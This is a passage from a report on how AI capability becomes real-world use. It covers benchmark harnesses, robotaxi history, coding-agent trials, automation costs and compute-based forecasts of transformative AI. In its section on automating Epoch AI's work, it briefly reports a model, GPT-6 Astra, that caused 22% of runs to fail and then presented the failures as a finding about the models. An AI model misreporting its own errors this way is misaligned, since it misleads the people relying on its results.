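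OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. On the public games, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

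In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a more complete experiment on a later model. It tested GPT-6 Astra on a restricted set of games at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The adapted harness retains the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, as OpenAI had done.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
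|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapted harness removes at least 95% of the shortfall from a 100% score in every row. With no reasoning effort, the shortfall drops from 64.8 points to 3.3, and at maximum effort it drops from 37.3 to 1.4. The harness adds fewer points at maximum effort (36, compared with 61 at no effort), which makes tooling and effort look like substitutes, but there are also fewer points left to gain. When applied to the shortfall, tooling and effort come close to the product rule, although scores this near 100% are a weak test of it.

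For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same two changes removed only 29% of the shortfall. This suggests a stronger model gains more from good memory, though the two tests used different sets of games. Memory wasn't a strict weakest link, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% while carrying forward only its own notes.

The harness gap persists for OpenAI's newest model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Measured progress also depends on the harness. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by 0.1 with the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve.

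Both results are valid, but for different purposes. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. OpenAI uses the adapted settings in its own products, so those scores are closer to what a customer would get. Switching to the adapted harness improved capability, and it also lowered cost at every level of effort.

A better model can write some of the tools that developers once had to build for it. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that searched for routes through a maze.

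### The rule at each scale

No single combination rule fits all of these results.

| Experiment | Scale | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, four design changes | About 10¹⁵ FLOP | Complements, though the strength is uncertain |
| Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM and Transformer | Up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs, then extrapolated | Complements: the better design gains more from compute |
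| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Additive scores, with compute gains that fall short of the product |
| Mohri and colleagues, filtering and compute | Up to a billion parameters, on scarce data | Substitutes |
| ARC Prize, tooling and reasoning effort | A leading commercial model | Roughly the product rule, applied to the shortfall |

The product rule remains a reasonable starting point, but forecasters should not multiply gains from separate experiments, because doing so overstated the joint gain almost threefold in two of these cases. It is safer to compare the full new recipe with the full old one, at close to the scale of interest.

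Scale dependence also changes the earlier example, in which a system needs 1,000 times more effective compute. With compute growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, reaching that level took 2.8 years. Suppose that some of the software progress depends on scale, at the rate implied by the 63% figure. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, software progress slows to about 2.4-fold, and reaching that level takes 4.5 years. It would take 3.9 years if software progress continued unchanged, and 5.6 years if its logarithmic growth rate halved. The rate comes from comparing Transformers with LSTMs, however, and the corresponding figure for improvements to current models could be much smaller or larger.

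## What deployed systems show about the last gap

Self-driving cars have the longest record of moving from capability to everyday use. Coding agents have a shorter one, with better experiments.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An onboard computer runs learned models that recognise objects, predict how they will move and choose a path. Most companies that run driverless taxis (robotaxis) also need detailed maps, remote staff who can advise a stuck car, and permits.

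In 2004 DARPA, a US defence research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along 142 miles of desert track. No vehicle got as far as eight miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The teams used similar kinds of sensors in both years, so the improvement probably came mostly from better software and more testing.

Google began its own self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. But Google reported to California's regulator that test drivers had taken control 341 times in 424,000 miles over the 14 months to November that year, or about once every 1,240 miles. Google's simulations suggested that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of these cases. The car could complete a demonstration trip but was far from reliable enough to make thousands of trips a day. Waymo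 did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Delays like this are hard to forecast because the required improvement is so large. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the company will accept only one every million miles. If the distance between mistakes doubles every year, the wait is ten years. If it grows fivefold every year, the wait is 4.3 years. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, the company also needs about three million miles without a dangerous mistake.

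Tesla repeatedly underestimated how long self-driving would take. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a coast-to-coast drive without human intervention by the end of 2017. In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither prediction came true. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026.

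Tesla relied mainly on cameras and expected data from its customers' cars to make up for the lack of lidar and detailed maps. It had far more driving data than its rivals, so the quantity of data is unlikely to have been its bottleneck. Onboard computing was at least part of the problem. Tesla had treated the computers in its older cars as sufficient before anyone knew how much computing self-driving required. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace them in many cars whose owners had paid for self-driving software.

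Waymo's research suggests that more data and compute would still improve driving models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh et al., 2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that prediction error fell steadily as training compute grew, much as it does for language models. As compute increased, the best model size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the best dataset size on a logarithmic scale. If compute is proportional to model size times data, a tenfold budget calls for a model about four times as big and 2.5 times as much data. Larger models also did better at controlling a simulated car. On the road, however, the model has to respond within a fraction of a second on the car's own computer, which limits its size. The study did not measure how crash rates change with compute, which a deployment forecast would need.

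Remote staff can make up for some of a car's remaining weaknesses. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. That is enough only if the cars need help at different times. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that some stopped in the road while waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service.

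Permits have also held companies back. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until a regulator voted to allow it in August 2023. The same vote covered Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. California suspended Cruise's permits that October, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. By August 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in several cities, but that month it received permission to test in New York City only with a trained person at the wheel, because state law required a driver.

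By then there was good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers where they operated. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The researchers work for Waymo, though their study passed peer review. It covered too few miles to compare deaths. At the American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than one death over that distance.

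Waymo has since expanded quickly. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

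State data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives there carry no passenger. The fare for each mile with a passenger therefore has to cover almost two miles of driving. Better scheduling or more customers could reduce that cost even if the cars drive no better.

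This history suggests that the bottleneck was different in each period, but several components were improving at once, and nobody can rerun the history with one held back to check.

| Period | Likely bottleneck | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Driving software | Vehicles went from under 8 miles to 132 with similar sensors |
| 2009–2020 | Reliability in rare situations | A solo demonstration ride came five years before a public service |
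| 2020–2023 | Reliability in dense cities, and permits | Full paid service in San Francisco waited for a vote |
| 2024–2026 | Local testing and permits, fleet size and cost per ride | Service spreads city by city, and many miles are empty |

### Whether coding agents save time

Software developers can adopt an AI tool without a permit or a new vehicle, so capability might turn into use more quickly in software. METR tested this in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. One participant reported on domenic.me that they had prepared 19 items of up to two hours each, including bug reports and missing tests.

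The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. AI slowed these developers down even though the models of early 2025 could already solve around half the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It covered 57 developers, including ten from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include no effect.

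METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

A trial can leave out most of the gain from AI if developers don't submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and five that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63%. If the developer submits only the first five, the measured saving is 10%.

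The original trial also had some selection of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tasks developers submitted, and AI may have helped more with those withheld.

Surveys avoid the problem of assignment but depend on people's judgement. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first figure covers a time when the trial was measuring a slowdown, although for a different group of people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between the effect people believed AI had and the effect measured.

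Within about a year, coding tools likely went from slowing down some experienced developers to speeding up many of them. The size of the change is much less certain, because increased adoption made it hard to measure.

### Working code and mergeable code

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's solution with automated tests. The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In March, METR (2026) published a study measuring this difference. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

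The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, after an adjustment for inconsistency in human reviews. To make the adjustment, METR also submitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model whose code they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

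Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown the progress made by Claude 4 Opus.

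METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The projects' normal automatic checks were also unavailable, and better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The acceptance rate seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark score, but this result was weak and disappeared among the leading models.

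Automated tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI has pointed out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so those tests may reject a different solution that works. This seemed rare in METR's study, where only one of the 27 issues METR checked had solutions that failed the tests but that maintainers approved.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, is designed to include the maintainers' standards in the score. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic problems and grading rules (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some rules are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that broke them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of all the rules it satisfies.

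One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text, but if a developer later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would move. The solution therefore failed a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers per task. It also checks thoroughness, for example whether a model that fixes a bug in one place finds the same bug elsewhere. The models' scores were further apart under this harder standard.

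| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the older version of the test and 28 on the newer one. So models that score similarly on an easier test can differ widely at the standard a firm needs.

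In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The share of its solutions that passed every blocker, and so were mergeable, must be at least that high, because failed solutions score zero and no solution can score above 100%. If the passing solutions averaged 85%, for instance, the share would be 58%. Even so, a large part of the best model's work would probably need revision before a maintainer accepted it. Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it sells a coding agent and enters its own model in the comparison.

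The same difficulty appears outside open-source software. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning experiments. The best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for its employees, but staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

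### The cost of replacing a person

A system that does a job well may still cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this was true of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would need to be, estimated the cost of building and maintaining such a system, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save.

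A study of computer vision gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did the checks instead would save about $14,000 a year in wages, less than it would cost to develop and run. Across the US economy outside farming, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work that firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. The study estimated that even if costs halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of the vision tasks to become profitable to automate.

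Much of the cost was fixed, so the cost per user fell as more users shared the system. If a system cost $70,000 a year, the bakery would lose money on it. Ten similar bakeries could pay $7,000 each and save money, provided the same system worked in all of them. A vendor could therefore make a task worth automating by finding more customers.

The study assumed that a firm would use its own labelled images to adapt a vision model to its task. General models can now interpret many photographs without that step, which removes some of the fixed cost. The 23% figure is therefore out of date, but it is still right to compare total cost with wages.

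The price of using general models has been falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), puts the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023.

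Individual cases vary widely around this average. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a capable system that costs ten times too much will become affordable in about 11 months, and one that costs 100 times too much in about 22. But that rate applies to a fixed level of performance, so a firm that always needs the strongest model has to pay whatever the newest one costs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

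Cheaper models also don't reduce the cost of the people who work with them. In the earlier invoice example, a 13-fold fall would cut the cost of running the AI system from 20 cents an invoice to 1.5 cents. If clerks handled only the difficult invoices, the total would fall from 50 cents to about 32, because 30 cents pays for the clerks. If an employee had to check every invoice, the total would fall from $3.20 to about $3.02, which is still more than the $3 the work costs without AI.

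### Gradual or sudden automation

Firms and workers would have less time to prepare if AI went from failing at most of a job to succeeding at it within a year. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether this happens. They turned more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations into written assignments for 41 language models. Experienced workers then gave over 60,000 ratings of whether a manager would accept an answer without edits.

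The models produced acceptable answers 60% of the time, answers at least as good as an average worker's 50% of the time, and better ones 27% of the time. Mertens and colleagues related the chance of success to the time T that a person would need:

probability of success = σ(α + β · log₁₀ T)

Here σ is the logistic function again, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They estimated β at −0.27, which means that making a task ten times as long would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's time-horizon data, β was −1.08, and the same increase in length would lower the rate from 60% to 34%.

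With the steep curve, a better model can turn many tasks of similar length from likely failures into likely successes, while with the flat curve, its success rate rises modestly on tasks of all lengths. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, which fits the flat curve. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

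The flat curve also makes some familiar measures misleading. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than a rise of 8 to 10 percentage points a year but describes the same improvement. With METR's steeper curve, the same yearly improvement in the odds of success would double the task length only about every 11 months. The growth rate of time horizons in one kind of work therefore can't be applied directly to another.

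Choosing shorter tasks does little to help a firm that needs high reliability if success rates barely change with task length. The leading models reached a 60% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks early in the study, but they never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, an assumption they consider optimistic.

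The survey's prompts contained all the necessary information and requested answers of no more than 700 words. The survey left out work that requires a model to search through files, use other software or talk to several people. Long jobs of that kind contain more steps that can go wrong, so their success curve might be steeper. This omission, as well as METR's focus on software, may explain why the survey's results differ from METR's.

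Gradual improvement can still lead to sudden adoption. If some firms accept a 70% success rate and others require 99%, firms will adopt a few at a time as the rate rises. If most firms require about 95%, they may wait for years and then adopt within months of each other. Mertens and colleagues measured success rates but not the rates firms require, so their results cannot rule out sudden adoption.

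Users can also experience steady progress as a jump. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the enthusiasm for coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he was saying that the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around December. Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long chain of steps, which could produce such an experience without any jump in the underlying model.

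### Limits that a better model can remove

Comparing the same system in different places can help distinguish a technical limit from a legal or organisational one. Waymo needed a person at the wheel in New York but not in Phoenix, which suggests the limit was legal, although streets and weather also differ. The opposite test is to change the model and keep the workplace the same. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The group now partly automates that work, and didn't have to change anything else in the office first.

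Liability is harder to classify, because it affects how much reliability a company needs. While a human driver supervises the car, the driver carries much of the blame for a crash. But in 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A company that removes the driver takes on most of the remaining responsibility, so software good enough to sell as driver assistance may be too risky to use in a driverless taxi.

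Hong and colleagues expect the gap between benchmarks and economic effects to narrow as models improve, because AI can take over each task once it meets the human standard. There is a good case that better models also ease non-technical limits. A model that can find the right files on its own needs less integration work, and one that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. A strong safety record gives regulators a reason to issue permits. Waymo's expansion after its crash comparisons fits this argument, though the company was also building more cars and gaining experience in new cities.

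But these limits may not ease as fast as models improve. A legislature may take years to change a law even when the evidence is clear, and a firm may keep a manual check until its auditors accept an alternative. METR notes that maintainers may also change their standards as AI writes more of the code, which could make the threshold easier or harder to reach.

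## Forecasts that set the threshold in effective compute

Some forecasters try to predict when most human work will be automated. They estimate how much compute would be enough, then when hardware, spending and software will together supply it. They can take the growth rates from past trends, but they have to base the compute requirement on an analogy or a theory because no one has yet observed automation on that scale.

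### Moravec's brain estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the required compute on the brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

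This was the third of the estimates that Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looks back on.

| Period | Method | Operations per second | When a machine could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | About ten years, with a project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | About 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
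| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, for $1,000 |

The requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold between the last two rows, yet the forecast date hardly changed, because computing had become cheaper faster than Moravec expected. The date depends as much on the budget as on the requirement. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10¹³ operations a second for about $6 million, long before anyone could buy that speed for $10,000.

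Moravec assumed that intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power". But his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's figures can't settle this disagreement, because they describe the speed needed to run a mind but not how anyone would find the right program. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines of 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, two decades after they were due to cost $1,000.

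### Biological anchors

Developers now create AI systems by training them, so later forecasts estimate training compute. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) introduced the best known of these forecasts, usually called biological anchors. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

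Cotra first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 algorithms. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but there are several ways to count the compute that went into "training" it. Cotra gave each method a probability, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
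| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that runs on as much compute as a brain | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with much slower feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All activity in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

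The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Training compute is roughly the compute per second of experience, times the horizon in seconds, times the number of examples, which depends on the size of the network. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and regarded the horizon as the largest uncertainty in her report.

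On the supply side, Cotra projected three trends separately:

- Algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. This is slower than the 16 months OpenAI had measured for image classifiers.
- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million or so.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

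If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes 2.6 years, and moving from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon median takes 13 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth drops to about 1.7-fold a year plus whatever economic growth adds, and each tenfold rise takes up to four years. The model can represent this slowdown because it keeps the trends separate instead of using a single growth rate for effective compute.

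The combined model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought it overstated the chance of very early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance in later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. The model's median date, in the 2050s, now looks too late, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues.

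### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the brain with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and data. Epoch AI used the law fitted by the Chinchilla researchers:

L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction. The closer the model's loss L is to E, the more scientific text a judge needs to read to tell whether a scientist or the model wrote it. Epoch AI considers a model a strong candidate for transformative AI if it can write paper-length scientific text that experts can't distinguish from a scientist's.

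A rough calculation converts this into a compute requirement. Each token gives an ideal judge L − E nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of ten to one takes ln 10 / (L − E) tokens. Epoch AI guessed that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, and that the text has to fool them for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. If the text has to fool them for 21,000 tokens, near the geometric mean of that range, an ideal judge must need about 400, so L − E has to fall to 0.0058. The model that reaches this with the least training compute has about 8 × 10¹⁴ parameters and is trained on 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.

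That is close to the middle of Cotra's anchors, but the agreement means little. Loss falls so slowly with scale that a text ten times as long needs about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's range for the length of the text is therefore enough to spread the compute estimate over about 13 orders of magnitude, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The calculation also requires about 7,500 times as many tokens as the 240-trillion-token web collection Mohri and colleagues considered.

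Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text so closely. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ FLOP and the result by five-sevenths. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 10³⁴ to about 10³¹·⁴ FLOP.

The supply side resembles Cotra's. For each year, the model multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and checks whether the product exceeds the requirement. In 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar bought 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many random draws of the uncertain inputs gave a median date of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The long tail probably comes from draws in which spending and algorithms reach their ceilings before the product exceeds the requirement.

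### Davidson's FLOP gap

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach each give a date for one threshold but cover little of the years before it, which Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff describes. Its central concept is the FLOP gap, the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that starts to automate tasks widely and AI that can automate all of them. Davidson estimated the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, at about four orders of magnitude, with another two between 1% and 20%. The evidence was indirect and included how quickly different abilities improve as models grow and how animal behaviour varies with brain size.

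In the model, partly capable AI speeds up its own development by attracting investment, once companies see how much it could earn, and by taking over some of the research on chips and algorithms. Growth rates are therefore an output of the model as well as an input, whereas Cotra and the Direct Approach project them from past trends. A wide gap gives these feedbacks more time to work before full automation, but it also means that effective compute has to grow more to get there.

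### GATE's automation formula

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, builds the FLOP gap into a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

Each investment has diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling the software research budget raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10%. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same budget produces less than half the original growth rate. The planner pays about twice the normal price for chips when expanding the world's stock of AI chips by a quarter in a year, and ten times the normal price when doubling it.

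The formula for automation has three parameters: T, the effective compute at which AI can do every task; Δ, the FLOP gap; and f₀, the share of tasks automated at the start. Between T/10^Δ and T, the share of tasks that AI can do with effective compute C is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ

with logarithms to base 10. Below that range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 100%.

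Suppose that full automation takes 10³⁵ FLOP, the gap is six orders of magnitude, and machines do 10% of tasks at the start. Their share of tasks begins to rise at 10²⁹ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 percentage points. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier examples, it crosses the gap in 6 / log₁₀ 12, or about 5.6 years.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can do | Years since automation began to rise |
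|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 10% | 0 |
| 10³⁰ | 25% | 0.9 |
| 10³¹ | 40% | 1.9 |
| 10³² | 55% | 2.8 |
| 10³³ | 70% | 3.7 |
| 10³⁴ | 85% | 4.6 |
| 10³⁵ | 100% | 5.6 |

If effective compute grew fourfold each year, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would take ten years. Halving the gap to three orders of magnitude would halve the time at any constant growth rate.

Davidson's research feedback would also shorten the time needed to cross the gap. Suppose that AI automates the same share of research tasks as of all tasks, does them instantly, and leaves people to divide their time among the rest. At 55% automation, researchers have half as many tasks as at 10%, so research goes twice as fast. If the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute rises in proportion, crossing the gap takes 2.8 years, and the last three orders of magnitude take about eight months. This exaggerates the effect, since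 faster research doesn't immediately lead to more chip factories and good ideas may get harder to find. In GATE, research depends on how much the planner spends on it, so automation speeds up research only by making the economy richer.

GATE's actual defaults give a gap of about the same width as the example, at a higher level of compute.

| Parameter | Default | Suggested range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
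| Effective compute for full automation | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's anchors |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance between the two | 55% | 40% to 80% | Trends and other forecasts |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Spending on compute and a study of past automation |

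The distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is 5.9 and automation starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁶. Because the gap is a fraction of the distance, the start of automation is less sensitive to T than the end is. Raising T from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ increases the compute needed for full automation by eight orders of magnitude, but increases the compute at which automation starts by only 3.6.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for the gap is thin. The 55% figure comes from combining forecasts that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade with a trend of compute growing by five orders of magnitude in that time. If GATE then shows automation rising sharply after about five orders of magnitude of growth, that result follows from the forecasts and isn't independent support for them.

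### Trading training for inference

A developer can also get more from a model by running it for longer on each problem, so GATE counts some inference compute towards capability:

C = C_train · ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the factor by which the developer increases inference compute, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. By default, m is 2 and ι can be at most 10⁵, so extra inference can make up for a training run that is up to 10²·⁵ (about 316) times too small. At twelvefold annual growth, that brings the date in every row of the worked example forward by 2.3 years.

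Doing so is expensive. The compute needed to run a digital worker, meaning enough AI to match one person at a task, is

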